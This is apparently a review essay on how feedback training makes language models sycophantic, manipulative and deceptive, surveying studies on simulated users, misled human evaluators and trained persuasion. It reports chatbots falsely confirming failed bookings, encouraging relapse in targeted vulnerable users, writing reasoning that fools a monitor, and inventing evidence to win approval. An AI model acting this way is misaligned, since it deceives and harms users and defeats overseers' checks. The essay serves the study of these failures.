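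The instructions given to AI judges can also introduce the preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write marking guides for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The guide for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning under 20 such guides, and under 20 that rewarded the reverse of each value. They then counted replies that showed *inappropriate agreement* by failing to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

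After 1,000 training steps, the rate was 39.9% with the guides that emphasised a value and 36.9% with their opposites, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference was 1.66 points at step 500, so it might have grown further with more training. However, the researchers had searched for values likely to cause the problem, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

The same study looked for a preference for agreement in three sets of human judgements. A language model scored which reply in each pair was more agreeable. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

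| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, wrong moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing chatbots | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider these preferences too weak and uneven to support the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Ties were the most common result, and the gaps were often largest where the user was right. A reward model trained on such data could still learn the cruder rule that agreement is good.

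A small gap in the data can also become a large one after training. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%. If this reflects a preference for agreement itself, the difference is about 0.36 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the best policy would multiply the odds of the more agreeable reply by over a thousand. Real training stops short of that. Agreeable replies may also have won because they were better in other ways. Meta's team did not train any models on the human data, so the study did not measure how much sycophancy the gaps would produce.

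The 23.4-point gap is harder to dismiss. On Chatbot Arena, people vote on replies to messages they wrote themselves, so someone who defends a bad decision also judges the reply that criticises it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such votes makes models more sycophantic than using separate raters, because people who share a misconception will reward replies that repeat it. The Chatbot Arena result is consistent with this, but the three datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the conjecture directly.

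If it is correct, training on live reactions should be riskier than training on the data used for the open models, because every thumbs-up in ChatGPT comes from the person whose message the chatbot answered. Meta's thumbs-up model scored flattery highly, and in simulations by Williams and colleagues, training on users' reactions produced extreme agreement. The stage-by-stage tests do not contradict this, because none of the three models trained on live reactions during its preference tuning. But the evidence from deployed products is thin. Neither OpenAI nor Meta has published a controlled comparison of sycophancy with and without a reward for users' reactions.

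Human approval may also have influenced the open models indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that commercial chatbots wrote much of the SFT data, and that those chatbots had already been through preference tuning. An open model can learn their habits by imitation before its own preference tuning begins. As a first check, they scored a public collection of human preferences and found less sycophancy in it than in the models' SFT or preference data. But this is weak evidence about the data the commercial developers used.

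### User profiles and memory

A chatbot can also become more sycophantic without further training if it is given more information about the user. Many assistants now insert a summary of the user, or parts of earlier conversations, before each new message. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o incident that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from five companies. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented people, each designed to get the model to agree. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

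A profile of a different person changed agreement little, so the match between profile and message matters. About 32,000 tokens of questions and answers on science, mathematics and coding reduced agreement by 1.45 points, which rules out length as the cause. Personal conversations of the same length raised agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they came from someone else. When a long conversation separated the matching profile from the message, the total increase fell to between 2.4 and 3.5 points.

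The 6.97-point effect was the largest that the study found on models' behaviour, more than twice that of the marking guides. But the two experiments used different models, and the preference gaps in human data are measured on a different scale, so the figures can't be used to work out how much each cause contributes to flattery. The test also probably exaggerates the effect in ordinary use. The profiles were accurate and relevant, whereas a real assistant's memory is often patchy, and most real messages are not written to invite agreement.

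### What sycophantic replies do to users

Whatever its source, flattery will survive training on feedback if people reward it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common flattery is by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

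The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that did one or the other. Afterwards they rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the difference in ratings between participants who were endorsed and those who were criticised.

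| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement. Neither a warm tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI detectably changed how people judged the dispute. Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain their effect.

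The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore compare endorsement only with criticism, and some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. In the third experiment, the change also may not have been for the worse. Nobody had judged who was at fault in those conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The community's verdict gives a clearer standard for the imagined disputes.

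People nevertheless preferred the replies that endorsed them, rating these 9–15% higher in quality and reporting more trust in the chatbot. Some described it as "objective" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. A company that trained on such ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

Participants were also about 13% more inclined to return to the sycophantic chatbot with similar questions. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, at least if the company measures satisfaction by whether people return. But the participants gave these answers minutes after a single exchange. Someone who follows flattering advice and loses a friend might trust the chatbot less a month later, or might never connect the loss to the advice. An experiment would have to track people for that long to find out.

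## Manipulation and deception learned from user feedback

Williams and colleagues studied whether training on users' feedback could teach a chatbot more harmful ways to earn approval than flattery, such as lying to people or encouraging their addictions. They used simulated users because repeatedly releasing such a chatbot to real people would have been expensive and in some cases unethical.

### Four simulated settings

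The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model from Anthropic, wrote openings for about 130,000 conversations in four settings.

| Setting | Simulated user | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Struggles with a problem such as gambling, drugs or anger, and is tempted to give in | Support for giving in | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
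| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool always fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Replies after the user had tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

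A second language model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They had found that a language model asked to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down itself was very bad at doing so only occasionally, as people do. The chatbot was trained on the labelled conversations and then produced the conversations for the next round.

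Because this ranking is relative, ten conversations in a batch of 160 always get a thumbs-up, even if they are only slightly better than the others. Small differences in ratings therefore have more influence than they would with real users, most of whom give no feedback.

Before training, the chatbot gave harmful replies mainly in the advice setting, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds of training, harmful replies became common in all four settings. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called this a temporary loan and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

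In the booking setting, the chatbot sometimes falsely claimed that a booking had succeeded. In other replies, it questioned the trip itself, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or ignored the failure and asked for more details. Its instructions made concealment easier, because they told it to handle errors "gracefully" and said that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. But they also told it not to give any ticket information that had not come from a successful search, so a made-up confirmation violated them.

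The advice setting gives the chatbot an incentive to influence users, like that found in recommender simulations. Simulated users who tried the harmful activity enjoyed it and then gave higher ratings, so the chatbot received more reward by changing what they did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic for users in general.

### How the chatbot singled out susceptible users

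At first, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. For the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then divided users into two groups. "Gameable" users had background descriptions that hinted at gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, and they rated encouragement highly. The others had descriptions that suggested independence, and they rated warnings highly. When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat the rest normally. The researchers report that it treated gameable users almost equally badly however many of them there were.

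An example with invented ratings shows why training favours this policy.

| Policy | Rating from gameable users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn everyone | 3 | 8 | 7.90 |
| Encourage everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourage only gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Targeting gameable users raises the average by only 0.12, but feedback from the other 98% does nothing to prevent it. If the network can tell the two groups apart, thumbs-ups from gameable users mainly change how it responds to people like them. Williams and colleagues argue that the number of such conversations matters more than their share, just as a language model can learn about Paris without Paris making up 5% of its training data. For a product with 500 million weekly users, 2% is 10 million people.

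The result depends on how reliably the chatbot can recognise these users. With the ratings above, encouragement earns a higher expected rating than a warning only if the person is more likely than not to be gameable. Suppose every gameable user shows some sign, such as asking for reassurance, and so do 1% of other users. About two thirds of the people who show the sign are then gameable, so encouraging them raises the average rating. If 5% of other users show it, only 29% of the people with the sign are gameable, and warning everyone earns the highest average rating. In the main experiment the sign was very reliable because Claude had written the descriptions to specification.

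Williams and colleagues also tested other signs, with half of the users gameable:

- **Favourite colour.** Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target them faster than when their descriptions suggested gullibility, perhaps because a description of someone as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful.
- **Clear differences in the message.** Without any background description, the chatbot again learned faster than in the main experiment.
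- **Subtle differences in the message.** The chatbot struggled to tell users apart from one message but had no trouble after two turns.
- **Identical openings.** The chatbot could only learn from how a user responded during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

The last result suggests that targeting can also harm people who never rewarded it. But when half of users are gameable, even a weak sign that someone is gameable is enough to make encouragement rewarding on average. The researchers expect the percentages to change with the mix of users, and these tests do not show whether targeting would still occur if gameable users were both rare and hard to recognise.

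### Why average test scores miss it

The researchers gave the trained chatbots two tests from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and a test of toxic language. Even chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. In the advice setting, measured sycophancy fell while harmful advice increased. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original model.

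The test questions do not include a description of a gullible user, so they don't trigger the behaviour. Reading ordinary conversations would help only a little, because a random sample of 100 would contain two gameable users on average and none 13% of the time. However, chatbots trained on some problems also behaved badly on related ones they had not seen in training, and the chatbot trained to give advice also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

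A reader of the researchers' online summary suggested adding descriptions of gameable users to the tests. Williams and colleagues replied that this would probably catch some of the behaviour but not all. A developer would also have to know which sign of gameability to add, and the favourite-colour experiment shows that the sign can be arbitrary.

Newer tests measure manipulation more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in which people in the US, the UK and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. The researchers recorded how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions changed. Such tests would be better at detecting what the therapy chatbot learned, but only if some participants resembled the people the chatbot targets.

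### Why safety data and filters did not solve the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples of safe behaviour from two public datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. But they improved the scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the chatbot had become safer. The examples probably taught the chatbot to answer the kinds of request they contained, while thumbs-ups from simulated users continued to reward encouragement in therapy conversations.

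The second approach used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to read each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. The researchers tried versions of this filter based on a simple question about harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict limit. They also tried adding the removed conversations to the thumbs-down group. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting, and serious problems remained.

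In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, and those it kept were fairly mild. The chatbot still learned to give extreme replies. Among the mild replies, slightly more encouraging ones got higher ratings, and training on this difference made encouragement more likely in general. By the end, the filter was removing almost all therapy conversations. Removing every harmful example may therefore not be enough if users consistently prefer the slightly worse of two acceptable replies, and that preference is much harder to rule out in a dataset.

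A developer would probably notice a filter that removed nearly everything. But if only 2% of users were gameable, the same change in behaviour would raise the share of removed conversations by at most about two percentage points.

Filtering failed differently in the booking setting. It stopped the chatbot from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. Hypothetical ratings again show how this can happen.

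| Reply after a failed booking | User's rating | Does the filter remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the error | 3 | No |
| Claims that the booking succeeded | 9 | Usually |
| Suggests reconsidering the trip | 7 | Seldom |

Without a filter, false confirmations fill the top sixteenth of conversations. When the filter removes them, the discouraging replies take their place and receive the thumbs-ups. Admitting the error still gets the lowest rating, so training continues to make that reply less likely.

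The researchers had told the filter that users could not see errors and that hiding an error was deception. The filter still let many of the discouraging replies through, perhaps because a remark about the weather looks like ordinary travel advice. Users would also find these replies harder to detect than a false confirmation, which they will discover when they try to use it. If they decide to stay at home, they may never learn that the booking tool had failed.

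Adding removed conversations to the thumbs-down group resembles Cursor's fix, which was to count invalid commands as failures, but it works only if the bad behaviour is recognised. A program can easily identify an invalid command, whereas GPT-4o-mini often missed subtle attempts to influence the user.

### Reasoning that justifies what training rewarded

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before replying, which it had not done during training. In one comparison, the user was a restaurant owner who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and was tempted to use it again to stay awake at work. When he was described as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the chatbot reasoned that he needed the drug to keep his job. When he was described as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, its reasoning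 covered the dangers of a relapse and other ways to cope.

The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and only rarely described a plan to exploit them. In the most extreme test, the description included a warning that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took the drug. The chatbot still recommended it in 19 of 20 attempts. In one, it reasoned that the doctors were wrong, and in another it misread the warning to mean that he would die without the drug. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do.

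This is weak evidence that the chatbot was plotting, or that it sincerely meant well. The reasoning a model writes in a scratchpad may not determine its reply. The researchers had also asked it to justify its motives repeatedly, because simpler instructions produced only vague statements about helping the user. Training had made certain advice likely, and a language model asked for reasons will usually write some that fit the advice it gives.

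Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found the same pattern without simulated users. They rewarded copies of the same small Llama model for complying with harmful requests or for consistently choosing one kind of option, such as a safe bet or a risky one. They then instructed each copy to follow principles that required the opposite behaviour. As training progressed, the models followed these principles less and wrote increasingly strained arguments that their choices complied with them. This happened whether training had favoured the safe bet or the risky one, so the effect doesn't depend on the rewarded behaviour being harmful. The arguments also misled a small monitoring model into approving some choices that it had rejected when it saw only the final answer.

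### How far the simulations apply to real users

The researchers themselves wrote the simulated users' preferences. In the overspending conversations, for example, they told the model playing a gameable user that this person would like the chatbot to approve of their spending, so it isn't surprising that a chatbot trained on such ratings learned to approve. The more informative results are that a few rounds of this training could undo the chatbot's safety training, that the chatbot could limit the behaviour to a small group of users, and that the obvious remedies failed.

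Williams and colleagues reply that they meant to show what can happen, not how often, and that targeting requires only a minority of users to give this kind of feedback. People may reward validation, fail to notice a chatbot's mistakes, or rate a reply before they experience its consequences. Some may deliberately reward bad behaviour. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback can spread false information to all of a model's users.

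Some evidence suggests that real users reward potentially harmful replies. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people who had sent personal messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

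This supports the assumption behind the simulations but does not show that training makes the behaviour worse. Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. They also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but did not train a chatbot with it. Given two replies to an artificial message, the reward model sometimes scored the riskier one higher, and it did not reliably discourage such replies.

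Meta's work on hearts is probably the closest to the simulations among published tests of training on real users' reactions. Han and colleagues found a small increase in unsafe replies, but reported nothing like the targeting in the simulations. However, they were not looking for it, and average scores could have missed it. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm involved companies known to optimise some kind of user feedback, including Chai. This suggests a link, but companion apps may also attract more vulnerable people, and Chai's published method only chose among draft replies.

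Another objection is that results from an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 reveal little about current systems. The researchers got similar results with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, and they expect better training methods to find manipulative strategies more easily. But a more capable model might also have safety training that is harder to undo. *CogManip* (2026) tested two newer models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4, by giving them hidden goals such as steering the user towards an option or increasing the user's dependence. Such goals could shift a model from openly manipulative arguments to subtler emotional pressure. This is limited evidence because the experiments instructed the models to pursue these goals and did not test what they would learn from feedback.

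The simulations also provide almost no evidence about manipulation that develops slowly. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two turns. They attribute this to their training method and expect longer-term manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. The theory of influence incentives makes this plausible, but these experiments do not confirm it.

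### A study with real evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether feedback training makes a model's mistakes harder for real people to catch. They used reinforcement learning to train small models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People then judged 250 answers per task from before and after training. The 35 people judging the reading task had three minutes per answer, and the ten students judging the programs had ten minutes. All earned more for correct judgements.

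For the reading task, the researchers compared a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments with a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
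|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the models' answers more often, although the answers became hardly any more accurate. In the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. One evaluator cited a reply's made-up statistics as the reason for agreeing with its wrong answer. In programming, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read and passed every test that the evaluators tried. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58%, although it had failed the evaluator's first test.

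The evaluators used the full three minutes in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. But the reading task was close to impossible in the time allowed, because a passage of that length takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Even before training, evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

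When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

### The challenge to the study

The flaws in the reward may have been unusually severe. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the study's code in a post for the machine learning conference ICLR, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that in the reading task, the reward model never received the passage, so it could not check whether an answer was correct. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound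 convincing.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer version of Llama and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy improved very little. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, though, so the newer model or the revised prompts must account for part of the difference.

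Wen and colleagues told the critics that the flaws were part of the design, because human judges with limited time cannot check a long text either. This fairly describes their evaluators, who had three minutes per passage, but it doesn't explain why the model in training also had to work without most of the passage, which a company would normally try to avoid. According to the critics, the paper did not mention either restriction.

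The critics did not repeat the tests on people, and the finding that the trained model's wrong answers misled evaluators more often still stands. But ordinary feedback training might not produce such a model. The programming result has fewer known flaws, although about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and programs were limited to 384 tokens.

The challenge also weakens some of the support for the simulations, because Williams and colleagues had cited this study as evidence that similar effects occur with real people. They argued that the study probably understated the risk from user feedback, since a model usually knows nothing about its annotators and so cannot target them individually. The critics, including Carroll, who co-led the simulations, still consider it clear that training on users' feedback can lead models to mislead people, but they don't think this study shows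 how often ordinary training on annotators' ratings does so.

### Competing for an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) replaced the individual user with an audience. Small Qwen and Llama models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message. Training then made the models more likely to produce the more popular version. A second method, used for the figures below, also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the messages for problems.

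| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresents the product | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Uses populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Contains election disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encourages unsafe behaviour in a post | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Contains disinformation in a post | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

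El and Zou emphasise the relative increases, such as 188.6% for disinformation in Qwen's posts. The rise in nine of ten comparisons suggests a general tendency, but many of the changes are tiny. In the sales test, Qwen made only about four more misleading pitches across 1,024 products. The largest increase, from about 17 to 49 Qwen posts with disinformation, is harder to attribute to chance, but the same training reduced the number of such posts from Llama from about 80 to 57.

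The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the audience could not check their claims against the original product description or news story. Inventing a detail that made a message more appealing therefore brought no penalty, just as a false booking confirmation brings none before the user tries to travel.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, one from before training and one from after. People preferred the later pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so what the model learned from simulated customers also appealed to human ones. But misrepresentation in these pitches had risen by only a third of a percentage point, so most of the added appeal must have come from other changes.

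## Training language models to persuade

El and Zou rewarded their models when an audience preferred a message, so any change in people's beliefs was a side effect. Developers can instead train for persuasion directly by rewarding a model for how much it changes people's opinions or choices.

A chatbot trained on approval tends to agree with its user, while one trained to persuade must argue with anybody who doesn't yet hold the intended view. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave a chatbot the same messages with instructions either to argue openly or to mention an argument in passing. A public reward model scored the openly argued replies 0.41 standard deviations lower, so training on approval alone would probably discourage open argument.

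*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A reward for changing opinions doesn't separate the two, because a false reason gets the same reward as a true one if it changes the listener's opinion by the same amount.

### Prompts, imitation and choosing among drafts

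The simplest way to make a model more persuasive is to tell it to be persuasive, which requires no training. Developers can also fine-tune it to imitate conversations that changed people's minds. Or they can use Chai's method of choosing among drafts with a reward model, in this case one that predicts changes of opinion. Reinforcement learning uses those predictions to train the chatbot itself.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 76,977 adults in the UK, none of which tested reinforcement learning. Each person rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models for two to ten turns, and then rated it again. The models had instructions to argue for one of 707 positions, balanced between left and right. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between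 these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinion about 3 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

To build the reward model, the researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the participant's belief would change. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 drafts, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted change.

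The gain from this method depends on how much the drafts differ in persuasiveness, and is almost nothing if they are nearly the same. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the best of 12 drafts is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.9 above it. A reward model that ranks drafts imperfectly captures only part of this gain.

The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect, in points on the 100-point scale. An asterisk marks a result that could be due to chance.

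| Change | Added effect | Effect without it | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | 8.3 | Down 10–16 points in the most persuasive models |
| Choosing among drafts, open models | +2.32 | 7.3 | Down 2.2 points |
| Choosing among drafts, commercial models | +0.63 | 9.8 | |
| Imitating successful conversations, open models | +0.26* | | Up 4.9 points |
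| Ten times more computing in pre-training | +1.59 | 10.6 | |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | 8.6 | Down 12.5 points |
| Information about the user | +0.43 | 8.5 | |

Choosing among drafts raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An organisation with little computing power could therefore build a fairly strong persuader. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts varied less. Imitation may have failed because some of the 9,270 training conversations succeeded thanks to an easily persuaded participant, which copying the replies would not reproduce.

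When Hackenburg and colleagues tuned models in the same way, the larger ones were more persuasive. Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3, both of which are probably much larger. It beat the August 2024 version by more than the 3.2 points that the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing. They attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training, which outsiders cannot inspect. The added persuasiveness may have been a by-product of training for some other aim.

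Personal information helped surprisingly little. Some models received a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and others also received details such as age and party, but no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. This is evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade mainly by tailoring arguments to individuals, although months of private conversation could give an assistant much more information than a few survey answers.

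### Why false claims increased

Prompting the model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than prompting it to tell stories, appeal to people's moral values or listen to the user first. The last two strategies were less persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion.

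To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 claims and used a version with web search to rate them. On 198 messages, the model's accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate.

The researchers then picked out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt and training. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 in an average conversation, and moved those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations. The most persuasive conversations therefore had about three times as many accurate claims as usual and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

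Falsehoods may be a by-product of making many claims quickly, rather than the reason the conversations are persuasive. Telling a large Llama model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Inaccurate claims also added nothing to persuasiveness once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

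False claims can become more common during training even if they don't make a model more persuasive. A model that runs out of relevant facts can keep making claims, and a reward for changing opinions penalises the false ones only if listeners notice them. In later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had made things up. Chatbots trained on simulated users' ratings invented booking confirmations because their reward had the same weakness.

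Accuracy probably matters more when the conclusion is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief. Prompting them to give only accurate information made them much less able to promote the theories. Political positions usually have some facts that support them, so a truthful model can still argue for them, but a conspiracy theory often has few. An accuracy rule would therefore prevent some harmful persuasion, but a model could still argue selectively from true claims.

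### Training on simulated audiences

El and Zou did change the models themselves. Their first method, *rejection fine-tuning*, trains the model to imitate each winning message and the reasoning that led to it. At first, this resembles a policy gradient in which the winning message earns 1 and the losing message 0. The second method also uses the audience's comments, which can show which part of a sales pitch worked, whereas a vote gives the whole pitch the same credit.

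The researchers used this second method to train models on two audiences, one described by short biographies and the other only by demographic details such as age and income. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the trained model's win rate against the original exceeded the 50% expected by chance, and how much the share of messages containing misrepresentation or disinformation changed.

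| Task and model | Extra wins, biographies | Change in false messages | Extra wins, demographics | Change in false messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | +0.4 | +7.8 | +0.1 |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | +0.3 | +7.1 | +1.1 |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | +1.5 | +4.9 | +0.5 |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | +1.3 | +7.1 | +0.1 |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | +3.1 | +5.7 | +2.1 |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | −2.3 | +5.8 | −0.2 |

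Models generally won more often after training and made slightly more false claims, but larger gains in success did not always come with larger increases in false claims. Qwen's sales pitches improved far more with the demographic audience than with the biographical one, yet misrepresentation rose less. El and Zou report a strong correlation between success and misbehaviour in eight of ten cases, but each case compares at most three versions of a model. They acknowledge that disinformation depends on how they describe the audience, while populist rhetoric increases with both descriptions.

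Simulated audiences make it practical to test thousands of messages, and in this study they predicted human preferences well. Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of comparisons judged by simulated customers, almost the same share as with real people. But the real people were choosing between descriptions, without having bought the product. A customer who orders a silicone phone case and gets a plastic one might return it, which neither audience could do. The simulations can therefore show what training on first impressions would reward, but not how much of a message's appeal would last once people acted on it.

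### Models against debaters and canvassers

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether skilled people could match the persuasiveness of commercial models that were prompted to use information but not specially trained to persuade. Participants in the UK typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The table gives the change in opinion compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

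| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

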